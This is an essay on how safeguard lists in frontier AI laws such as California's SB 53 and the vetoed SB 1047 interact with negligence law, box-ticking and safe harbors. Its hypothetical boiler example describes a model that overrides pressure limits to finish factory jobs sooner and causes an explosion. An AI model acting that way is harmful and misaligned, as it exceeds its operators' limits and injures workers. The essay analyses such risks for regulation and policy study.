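# Safeguard lists in frontier AI law: box-ticking, safe harbor or minimum standard

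## What is a safeguard list, and what can it do in law?

A safeguard list is a set of safety measures or subjects that a law or code sets out for AI developers, such as testing a model for certain dangers, guarding it against theft and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 contains one, as do laws in New York and Illinois and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also contained one. Readers disagree about what such a list will do. Some expect a company to fill in the paperwork and carry on as it would have anyway. Others expect the list to help a company defend itself in court when a person it has harmed sues. Still others regard the list as a minimum, with a wider duty to take care that continues to apply beyond it.

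These laws apply to frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company needs to know early whether a law covers its model, so legislators usually set the threshold by the computing power used in training. SB 53, for example, covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

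California became the first US state with a statute aimed at frontier AI safety when it enacted SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers gave their reasons in the act's opening findings (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). They feared that careless development could lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks or loss of control, and they observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer reported enough, or consistently. A list requires every developer to do what the more careful ones already do. The legislators did not assume that their list would be enough to ensure safety, since they also wrote in the findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

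### Measures and subjects

Some safeguard lists are lists of measures, meaning they name things to do. For example, California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Anyone who knows the dates of discovery and reporting can check whether the developer met the deadline.

A list of subjects leaves more to the developer. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One of them is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. AGORA's text of the act contains no rule on who those third parties should be, what they should test or which result should stop a release. The developer decides these points itself and must then comply with what it wrote. A vague paragraph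 might satisfy this kind of requirement, unlike a deadline for reporting incidents, which a developer either meets or misses.

### Rules, standards and the duty of care

A rule is a requirement whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts. A standard leaves a court or regulator to supply the content afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives an example closer to safeguard lists: a law can name the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide later which ones those are. (Schuett and colleagues write "principle" where Kaplow writes "standard". Technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, are a separate thing.)

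Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People who can easily find out what a rule requires are also more likely to do it. But the drafters of a rule must know which behavior would be adequate, and for frontier AI they often don't. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as practice matures.

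The difference is one of degree and does not depend on wording alone. Kaplow notes that a ban on "hazardous substances" works almost like a list if everybody knows that judges will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals. Similarly, if developers come to expect that courts will look at a safeguard list and little else, the list could in practice turn an open-ended duty into something like a rule, without any clause to that effect.

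That open-ended duty is the general duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions whether or not a list names them. VCU Libraries' textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* describes it as the duty not to cause harm or an unreasonable risk of harm. The usual test, as given in Lewis & Clark Law School's handout *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, is what a reasonable and prudent person would do in the same or similar circumstances. The duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense because nobody knows its exact content until a court applies it to the facts.

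Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take such care. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, count four elements, which nearly every US state uses:

- duty: the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care
- breach: the defendant did not take it
- causation: the breach led to the injury
- harm: the person suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes.

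A safeguard list matters mainly in deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care. A developer that has done everything on the list will argue that it took reasonable care, and legislatures or courts have to decide how much weight to give that argument.

### What compliance can do

Compliance with a list can have any of five legal effects, from weakest to strongest.

1. None beyond avoiding a fine. The regulator has no case against the developer, and a court hearing an injured person's claim gives no special weight to the fact that a statute demanded the tests.
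2. Evidence of care. The jury may count compliance in the developer's favor and may still find negligence. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, identifies this as the majority rule in the United States.
3. A rebuttable presumption of care. The court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. EU product law has a relative of this, the "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that a company following certain official technical standards also complies with the regulation behind them. That presumption concerns the regulation and does not by itself answer a negligence claim.
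4. A complete safe harbor. A developer that meets the stated conditions escapes liability, even if the injured person can prove carelessness.
5. A ceiling. The list displaces other law, so that nothing beyond it is required of anyone.

A safeguard list is a minimum standard when compliance has no further legal effect, counts as evidence in the developer's favor, or raises a presumption in the developer's favor. Developers must meet the list, and the law may still require more of them. Legislators can make this clear with a savings clause, which leaves other duties and remedies in force.

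The terms floor and ceiling come largely from disputes over federal and state power in the United States. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, explains that a federal floor leaves room for stricter state rules and for the common law, which judges develop case by case, while a federal ceiling shuts both out. Buzbee (2009) adds that ceilings have been far less common. For example, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that a federal act bars all state-law claims that a vaccine has a defective design (cited in Geistfeld). The same law can be a floor for some rules and a ceiling for others. SB 53 has a savings clause that preserves duties under other law, but it bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

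A safe harbor and a ceiling both protect a developer that complies, but a safe harbor applies to each company individually, and a company loses it by failing a condition. A ceiling changes the law for everyone and prevents state legislatures from requiring a longer list.

### What breach can do

The effects of breaking the list are not simply the reverse of these. First, the state can seek a penalty. Under SB 53, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

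An injured person has to rely on another doctrine, which US lawyers call negligence per se. *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a defendant as negligent if it violates a statute without excuse, the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. The court then no longer asks what a reasonable developer would have done, because the statute already sets the standard. The victim must still prove that the violation caused the harm. A violation is excused, for example, if the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply, or if it violated the statute because the authorities presented the requirement to the public in a confusing way.

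In some places a violation is only evidence for the jury to weigh. CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* reprints a 2019 case from the District of Columbia in which a woman fell at a gap between a landing and a ramp. Her expert testified that the gap broke the building code. The trial judge let the jury treat a breach of the code as evidence of negligence but refused to instruct that it settled the question, and the appeal court agreed. The statute also has to cover the victim. In another case in the same chapter, a repairman fell from a restaurant's ladder and relied on a state ladder regulation. The regulation did not cover independent contractors like him, so he had only an ordinary negligence claim about grease on the pavement.

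For AI developers, this probably makes a list of measures riskier to break than a list of subjects. A skipped test might have caught the fault that injured someone, whereas a missing chapter in a published framework is unlikely to injure anyone directly. A more exact commitment also makes a claim easier. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a record, required by regulation, in which a developer would declare how long its test results remain valid, how it will monitor the system and what it will fall back on if something goes wrong. A developer that ran the system past the expiry date without renewing the record would violate a filed duty, and nobody would need to argue about whether it had acted reasonably.

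Critics have long complained that courts treat breach as decisive but compliance only as evidence. Geistfeld replies that both results follow if the requirement is a minimum. A company that falls below the minimum has taken too little care, but meeting it does not prove that the company has taken enough.

### One case, five outcomes

Suppose a statute requires three tests for a new model: whether it helps people build weapons, whether it can hack, and whether it escapes human control. A developer runs all three properly and the model passes. But its engineers notice a danger that isn't on the list. When the model operates factory equipment, it sometimes overrides pressure limits to finish a job sooner. In a memo, the engineers estimate a 5 percent chance of an accident costing $200 million, and say a fix would cost $2 million. Managers release the model without the fix, a boiler explodes,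 and the injured workers sue. Both sides agree that the developer owed the workers a duty and that the fix would have prevented the explosion, so they argue about whether the developer breached that duty.

Courts often compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Reasonable care requires the precaution if B < PL. Here B is $2 million and PL is 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million, so the developer should lose if the law contains no safeguard list.

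| Effect of compliance | What the three passed tests are worth | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond avoiding a fine | They keep the regulator away; the workers' claim turns on B and PL | Workers |
| Evidence of care | The jury may weigh them, but none concerned pressure limits | Workers |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the developer took care, and the memo can overturn it | Workers, thanks to the memo |
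| Complete safe harbor | They end the claim | Developer |
| Ceiling | They are all that the law required | Developer |

Geistfeld explains why the tests are weak evidence here. If legislators have dealt with one risk, a court can fully accept their judgment on it and still find that a second risk they never considered called for a further precaution. The result changes if a regulator did consider the second risk. Had an agency studied pressure overrides and concluded that the $2 million fix cost more than it was worth, the workers would be asking the court to reverse that conclusion. Compliance could then be a complete defense even without a statutory safe harbor.

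The memo matters most under the presumption. Internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what a company knew or could have foreseen, which *Operational Agency* (2026) calls well established in products liability law. Without the memo, the workers might well lose. The effect of the presumption itself is less clear, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already bears the burden of proof. For the presumption to make a real difference, a legislature would have to set the standard of proof for rebutting it, such as clear and convincing evidence.

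Under the safe harbor, the outcome depends on the conditions for protection. The developer wins because it only had to pass three tests. If the statute had withheld protection from companies that knew of a serious unlisted danger, the workers would have a good case. They could also sue if the developer had skipped the hacking test, but the skipped test would not prove their claim, since it had nothing to do with the boiler. A federal ceiling would also matter after the trial, because the state where the boiler exploded could not add a test for pressure overrides and would have to wait for Congress or a federal agency to do so.

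This developer could fairly be called a box-ticker, because it met the wording of every item and did nothing about the danger it knew of. Box-ticking describes how a company behaves, whereas "minimum standard" describes a list's legal effect, so both terms can apply to the same list. The list was a minimum standard in every version of the story in which the workers won. Statutes and judgments can show whether a list has that effect. Evidence of box-ticking has to come from what companies do, and it is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks were still limited, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standardized external audits existed.

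## Why might a list lead to box-ticking?

Developers have worked under frontier AI laws for only a short time, so people who expect box-ticking argue mostly from incentives. Their argument goes like this:

1. A list names things that tend to go with safety, such as a completed test or a published plan. These are proxies. Lawmakers use them because nobody could check an item that just read "be safe".
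2. Satisfying a proxy usually costs less than making a model safe.
3. The regulator checks the proxies, since those are what it can see.
4. The developer therefore puts its effort into the proxies, and some of that effort comes at the expense of dangers that aren't on the list.
5. The technology changes and the list doesn't, so the proxies have less and less to do with the real dangers.

Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of companies gaming rules. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory test, and Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that recognized the test and cut emissions while it lasted. The cars polluted far more on the road. Box-ticking doesn't require breaking the law, as Volkswagen did, but the case shows how much a test result can differ from what the test is meant to measure.

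### A cheap test and a thorough one

The result of the hacking test in the boiler example depends on how hard the tester tries. Elicitation means drawing out a model's hidden abilities by giving it tools, rewording the prompts or training it further. Schuett and colleagues note that it can significantly raise the abilities that testers observe. A developer that only asks the model a few questions and one that spends two months on elicitation have both tested whether the model can hack.

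Suppose a quick test costs $10,000 and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a dangerous skill if the model has one, while a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 90 percent chance. There is a 5 percent chance that the model has the skill and that a criminal will use it to do $100 million of damage unless the developer finds it before release. Assume the developer can cheaply fix whatever it finds. The thorough test then costs $990,000 more (B) and reduces the expected damage by (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.05 × $100 million, or $3 million (PL). Because B is less than PL, reasonable care requires the thorough test. But a developer that worries only about the statutory penalty will run the quick test, particularly since a bad result might delay the release.

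To write the thorough version into the list, lawmakers would have to know what it consists of. Schuett and colleagues doubt that they do, because the best elicitation method can differ from one model to the next, and the people who know it work for the developer. A method that was thorough when the legislature voted may also be weak two years later.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a list draws effort away from other dangers, because a developer can complete the list and then keep looking. A list makes things worse only if it displaces something useful. That could happen if there are few safety staff and the paperwork takes up their time, or if managers treat a completed list as proof that a model is ready. At a company that would otherwise have done nothing, even the quick hacking test is an improvement. California's legislators had such companies in mind when they complained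 that not every developer reported enough. The net effect of a list therefore depends partly on how many developers were already doing more than it requires.

### Why legislators write lists anyway

Rules are attractive because, as Kaplow points out, they take more work to write but save work each time somebody applies them. Whether to write one therefore depends on how often people will use the law. If a rule takes W more work to write and saves S each time somebody applies it, then over n applications it saves work overall if nS > W.

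Suppose detailed testing rules cost $3 million more to write than a one-line duty to test adequately, but save $50,000 per model. If five developers each release four models a year, the rules pay for themselves after three years, or 60 models. If they go out of date after one year, they save only $1 million, and the legislature would have done better with the one-line duty. A deadline for reporting incidents carries less of this risk because it costs little to write and goes out of date slowly.

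People also tend to follow a requirement they can easily look up. This helps lists work, but it also means that a list does more harm if it names the wrong safeguard.

Drafters might hope to fix a crude list by adding detail. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate choice from whether lawmakers fill in its content beforehand or a court does so afterwards. A longer list can cover more dangers and spare more harmless models, but it also gives a company's lawyers more wording to interpret in the company's favor.

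### Creative and symbolic compliance

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes how lawyers use a law's wording for what McBarnet calls creative compliance, which means following the letter of the law in a way that defeats its policy. A company looks for gaps, exemptions it can fit into, and precise definitions it can avoid. McBarnet interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia, partly in joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts.

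One of her examples is British national insurance, a payroll charge. Financial firms avoided it by paying part of their staff's salaries in shares. Parliament extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognized exchange, so firms started paying in fine wine, which employees could also turn into cash at once.

In another example, British companies kept debt out of their accounts. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent that wanted to hide risky borrowing could own exactly half the shares of a new company and let its bank own the rest. Each side appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent controlled the new company, but the company met neither part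 of the definition of a subsidiary, so the parent could leave its borrowing out of the accounts. McBarnet reports that well-known companies routinely used devices like this in the 1980s.

Frontier AI laws contain definitions of the same kind. If a developer stopped training a model just short of 10^26 operations, the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, however dangerous it was. McBarnet's explanation depends not only on precise wording but also on an attitude that treats law as material to work on, and the money to pay for that work. Frontier developers have the money. Evidence is needed to establish whether they have the attitude, which may differ from one company to another.

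An organization can slip into box-ticking simply by building the structures that outsiders expect to see. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this symbolic compliance in her research on American employers and civil rights law. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signaled respect for the law whether or not they changed how managers treated people.

Courts and regulators can make box-ticking worse by rewarding companies for having compliance structures. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, observes that US law in fields from environmental protection to health care reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance program. She finds little evidence that these programs prevent misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't. If she is right, the law reduces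 companies' liability in exchange for programs that do little for the public.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest treatment of box-ticking in frontier AI regulation, though it comes up in only one of the eleven points on which they compare rules with principles. Besides encouraging box-ticking, rules catch harmless cases, miss harmful ones, need frequent updates, and give companies little reason to invent better safeguards. But rules also offer more legal certainty, are easier to verify and cheaper to enforce, and leave lawmakers clearly responsible for whether the requirements achieve their purpose. Principles shift part of that responsibility to companies, and cautious companies may then do too much while reckless ones do too little.

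A legislature can decide separately how specific to make each requirement. Schuett and colleagues ask how well anyone understands the risk, whether a known behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They also ask whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the detail. They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government published before its 2023 AI summit.

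| Practice | Suitable specificity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policy (which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards) | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Rather abstract | The science is young and elicitation varies by model |
| Reporting and information sharing | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
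| Security controls | In the middle | Details vary, but national security experts have useful knowledge |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Software companies have established programs to copy |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific | Existing standards can be adapted |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Little agreement on which research matters most |
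| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks in a dataset |

They call their method coarse and say they are substantially uncertain about the exact placings, but there is a pattern. The practices that suit precise rules mostly involve passing information to somebody else. Precise rules are most likely to go wrong when they cover testing a model for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about the result. A legislature that lists only what it can specify well will therefore end up with a list that is largely about disclosure.

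SB 53, with its exact reporting deadline and its open-ended framework, roughly fits this pattern.

Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but they also want regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how developers apply them. Regulators would need powers to investigate and correct a company's practices. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues also advise governments to build up their own expertise urgently and to turn principles into rules as good practice becomes clear.

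Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. The shift came after critics had found the rules burdensome and the Three Mile Island accident had shown that they did not prevent serious failures. They think AI is different because nuclear technology came out of the military, so its first regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less.

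### Do their assumptions hold in late 2026?

The advice depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues label A to G. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of the assumptions are wrong. The verdicts below are judgments, and some could easily change.

| Assumption | Late 2026 | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A. Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Holds | Lawmakers can write measures that last |
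| B. Many safety practices are new | Mostly holds, less so for incident reporting | Lawmakers can copy settled practice into rules |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Probably holds | Fixed rules sacrifice less innovation |
| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds | Principles need little supervision |
| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Probably holds for most enforcers | Regulators can write good rules themselves |
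| F. Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful where no office has that job | Principles go unenforced, and checkable rules become the better option |
| G. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the large ones | Smaller companies need clearer rules |

The assumption that risks change quickly has held up well. Schuett and colleagues counted GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the frontier, and discussed agents that act on their own largely as a future danger. Developers have since replaced all three models several times and now sell agents as ordinary products. A detailed list from 2024 would have been written for a different kind of system.

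Safety practices have matured, but most are not yet ready to be written into rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no standardized external audits. Developers remain in the best position to improve these practices, mainly because they decide who gets full access to their models. Legal uncertainty is a weak objection to the principles in SB 53, because the law requires frameworks only from large developers, which can afford lawyers.

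Schuett and colleagues admit that the gap between private and public interests could support either principles or rules, since companies that put profit first will interpret principles to suit themselves and will also game rules. The gap is therefore a weak reason to choose one approach over the other, but it does support close supervision under both.

The remaining assumption is that a regulator can recognize good practice even if it couldn't have prescribed it. This is generally plausible, just as an editor can judge a novel without being able to write one. But SB 53 gives no office the task of approving a framework before a developer releases a model. The attorney general can sue over a violation, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but neither job amounts to the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues had in mind. California has in effect adopted the flexibility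 they recommended without the supervision that was supposed to make it safe. If no state provides that supervision, their reasoning favors more checkable items, despite the risk of box-ticking.

### Open duties can also be met on paper

A company under an open duty may produce a document instead of thinking about safety for itself, as critics of lists often assume it will. The Nimrod Review, a British official inquiry published in 2009, examined the loss of a military aircraft over Afghanistan that killed all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, the same kind of document that some people now propose for AI. The review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. This happened even though they had been asked to show that the aircraft was safe, not to complete a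 short list of tests.

The employers Edelman studied were in a similar position, because civil rights law was vague about what compliance required. She gives this vagueness as part of the reason that visible offices and procedures came to stand for compliance. The compliance programs in Krawiec's article are also judged by whether they are "effective", which is an open-ended test.

Principles can even turn into lists. British judges tried to stop artificial tax schemes by looking at the substance of a transaction rather than its legal form. In the leading case they remarked that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". McBarnet reports that tax planners took these remarks as instructions, writing a business purpose into the minutes of later schemes and stretching out the timetable. Something similar could happen after the first big negligence case against an AI developer.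 If a judge mentions that the company never hired an outside tester, its competitors could all hire one, and some could choose a tester who is unlikely to find much.

Vague duties are also hard to enforce against a company with good lawyers. From 1991, Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, could insist on a "true and fair" picture even where a company had followed every specific rule, and a court could make directors pay personally for correcting the accounts. McBarnet found that ten years later the panel had never used the true-and-fair principle to stop creative compliance. It had applied a related principle, that accounts must report the substance of transactions, only once, against a small company. The panel had reason to be cautious, because losing a case could encourage imitators or lead to demands for compensation, and even winning would show other companies'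 lawyers how the judge had reasoned.

McBarnet sees some value in this uncertainty. A company that doesn't know exactly what a principle forbids may act more cautiously, and an untested power can frighten people more than one that has failed in court. But the fear fades if the regulator never acts. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with less information, because developers hold the evidence about what their models can do.

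A list has the practical advantage of making omissions visible. If the law requires a hacking test and the developer has no record of one, a regulator doesn't need to win an argument about what reasonable companies do. A list also helps employees who want more testing. Under a general duty of care, an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing has to persuade her managers that the test is worth the delay. If the statute names the test, the managers have to explain to the company's lawyers why they want to skip it. A list helps much more with getting a test done than with making it a good one, and the engineer would still have to persuade her managers to do it well.

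### When to expect box-ticking

Both lists and open duties can result in mere paperwork, so the useful question is when a list makes this more likely. The argument leads to several testable predictions.

1. Developers will do the minimum mainly on items that a document can satisfy. The same company would report incidents on time and publish a vague paragraph about third-party assessment. Detailed frameworks from companies that face no pressure to provide detail would count against this.
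2. Box-ticking will be common where a quick test and a thorough one both satisfy the wording. Independent testers should then find dangerous abilities that the developers' own tests missed. If the two sets of results usually agree, developers are testing properly.
3. Quality will depend on whether anyone can reject the work. A developer that operates in several places should write better documents for a regulator or auditor who can send them back than for an office that only files them.
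4. Developers that used to do more than the list requires will cut back after it takes effect. If they keep up their other precautions, then the list has not drawn effort away from them, and its worst effect is some extra paperwork.
5. The problem will grow as a list ages. A rising share of serious incidents should involve dangers that no item covers, unless somebody updates the list.
6. Companies will stop at the list more often where compliance ends their liability. In the hacking example, the $3 million of expected damage gives a developer a reason to pay for the thorough test only if it might have to compensate the victims. A complete safe harbor removes that reason, whereas a list that works as a floor leaves it in place.

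## How did SB 1047 tie its list to reasonable care?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined a long safeguard list with a duty to take reasonable care. Courts would have treated a developer's work on the list as evidence of whether it had taken that care. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it passed both houses at the end of August, but the governor vetoed it a month later. No court ever applied it, so its text is the main guide to the effects it would have had.

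A developer came under the bill if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The safety duties concerned only "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly
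- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

The boiler explosion in the earlier example would probably not have qualified, because the loss was only $200 million. The injured workers would have sued for ordinary negligence, as they could have without the bill.

### The list and the duty around it

| Stage | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down completely; write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol |
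| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them; take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable |
| Afterwards | Re-evaluate the safeguards every year; hire an outside auditor every year from 2026; send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

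Some of these items, such as the ability to shut a model down, are plainly measures that a developer either has in place or doesn't. The protocol was closer to a list of subjects, since the developer chose its own tests and safeguards. But it had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if they worked, and it had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. A vague paragraph about testing would therefore have violated the bill, even if the protocol mentioned every required subject.

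The list was also open-ended. Before training, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, so it couldn't excuse the lack of an obvious safeguard by pointing out that the list didn't include it.

Separately, the bill barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This bar depended on how dangerous the model was, regardless of the developer's effort. For example, a developer might test a model properly, find that it can help design a pathogen, and be unable to fix the problem after six months of work. Even if the developer had completed every item on the list and been careful throughout, it still couldn't release the model.

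### How the protocol counted as evidence

To decide whether a developer had taken the reasonable care that the bill required, a court would have considered:

1. the quality of the developer's protocol
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
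4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive".

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a power grid and cause $600 million of damage. The developer, Alpha, had promised in its protocol to run only the quick hacking test from the earlier example. Alpha ran that test, which counts in its favor. But the quality of its protocol and the rigor of its investigation count against it, because it could have afforded the thorough test, which was three times as likely to reveal the danger. A court could decide that Alpha followed its protocol but failed to take reasonable care.

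Another developer, Beta, promised the thorough test and then skipped it to meet a launch date. Beta's protocol was better than Alpha's, but the bill required developers to implement their protocols as written. Beta therefore violated the bill, regardless of how careful a court found it to be overall.

SB 1047 treated compliance with its list as evidence of care, the second weakest of the five legal effects that compliance can have. A developer could not have used the list as a safe harbor. The drafters wrote a presumption only for a minor duty: courts would presume that a developer had properly informed its staff of their whistleblower rights if it gave notice in one of two specified ways. They wrote none for the safety duties, and the bill's savings clause left duties under other law in place.

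A developer also could not safely have treated the list as a form to fill in. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

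The annual statement of compliance would have made carelessness easier to prove because, like the engineers' memo in the boiler case, it would have recorded what the company knew before an accident. A senior officer had to sign the statement, which had to include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

The bill put less pressure on a developer whose weak protocol had not led to harm or imminent danger, because the attorney general could ask a court to order improvements but could not obtain a fine. No official had to approve the protocol before training or release. The four considerations applied only to the care that the bill required, and only the attorney general could sue a developer for failing to take that care. In an injured person's ordinary negligence claim, the protocol could have served as evidence, but the court would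 not have had to follow the four considerations.

### What the earlier drafts did

The relation between the list and the duty changed several times before the final vote. The March draft exempted developers from most of the list if they could make a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) that a developer had to determine, before training, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of an April draft, calls this a "limited duty exemption".

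The exemption worked like a safe harbor, because a developer could avoid most of its duties by judging its own model safe. An unreasonable judgment gave no protection, but a developer that made an honest mistake still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to judge a model before training it but couldn't test it until after training. The Senate committee replied that the draft didn't forbid anyone to train a model. Developers only had to ask whether they could rule out the danger, and most would probably decide they couldn't and take the listed precautions instead.

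In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It quoted the chamber's complaint and added that a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky had little reason to exempt some of them. After this change, every developer of a covered model had to do everything on the list.

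The early drafts also required developers to implement all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and from a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division. It also included industry best practices, including the precautions and tests of developers with comparable models. The list would therefore have grown whenever an agency issued new guidance or the industry adopted a better test, without another vote in the legislature. The chamber's coalition objected that nobody knew what would qualify as an industry best practice.

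The Assembly committee's amendments replaced the duty to implement guidance with a duty to "consider" it. Official guidance was no longer part of the list, but it still mattered to the duty of care. A developer could depart from it for a good reason, but would have had trouble showing reasonable care if it had never read the guidance. The final bill kept the weaker verb and also required developers to consider industry best practices.

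Before the amendments of August 15, a developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

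Even the most diligent developer can't give reasonable assurance if the science of testing is too immature to justify confidence in any large model. It can still take reasonable care, because care depends on what the developer does rather than on how much confidence the evidence supports. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change from assurance to care probably meant less rigor in safety and more legal certainty, since courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for hundreds of years. Diligence alone was still not enough, because the bill still prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

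The same amendments added the four considerations, which made the protocol formal evidence of care. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or imminent danger.

### Anthropic's case for judging outcomes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had proposed part of this arrangement in a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators stopped trying to decide in advance which precautions developers should take. It wanted the law to punish developers whose poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe, and otherwise to do little more than require developers to be honest about their protocols.

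Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe good precautions. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. It thought state officials, who had never built a frontier model, would be even more likely to require the wrong things. If developers were instead liable for disasters, they would have a reason to use what they knew and to change their methods as they learned.

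Anthropic proposed three rules. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that they had published it and told the truth about following it. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice or the relevant standards and this weakness had helped cause the catastrophe. Anthropic also suggested that courts consider the protocol's quality as a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature adopted this suggestion in August.

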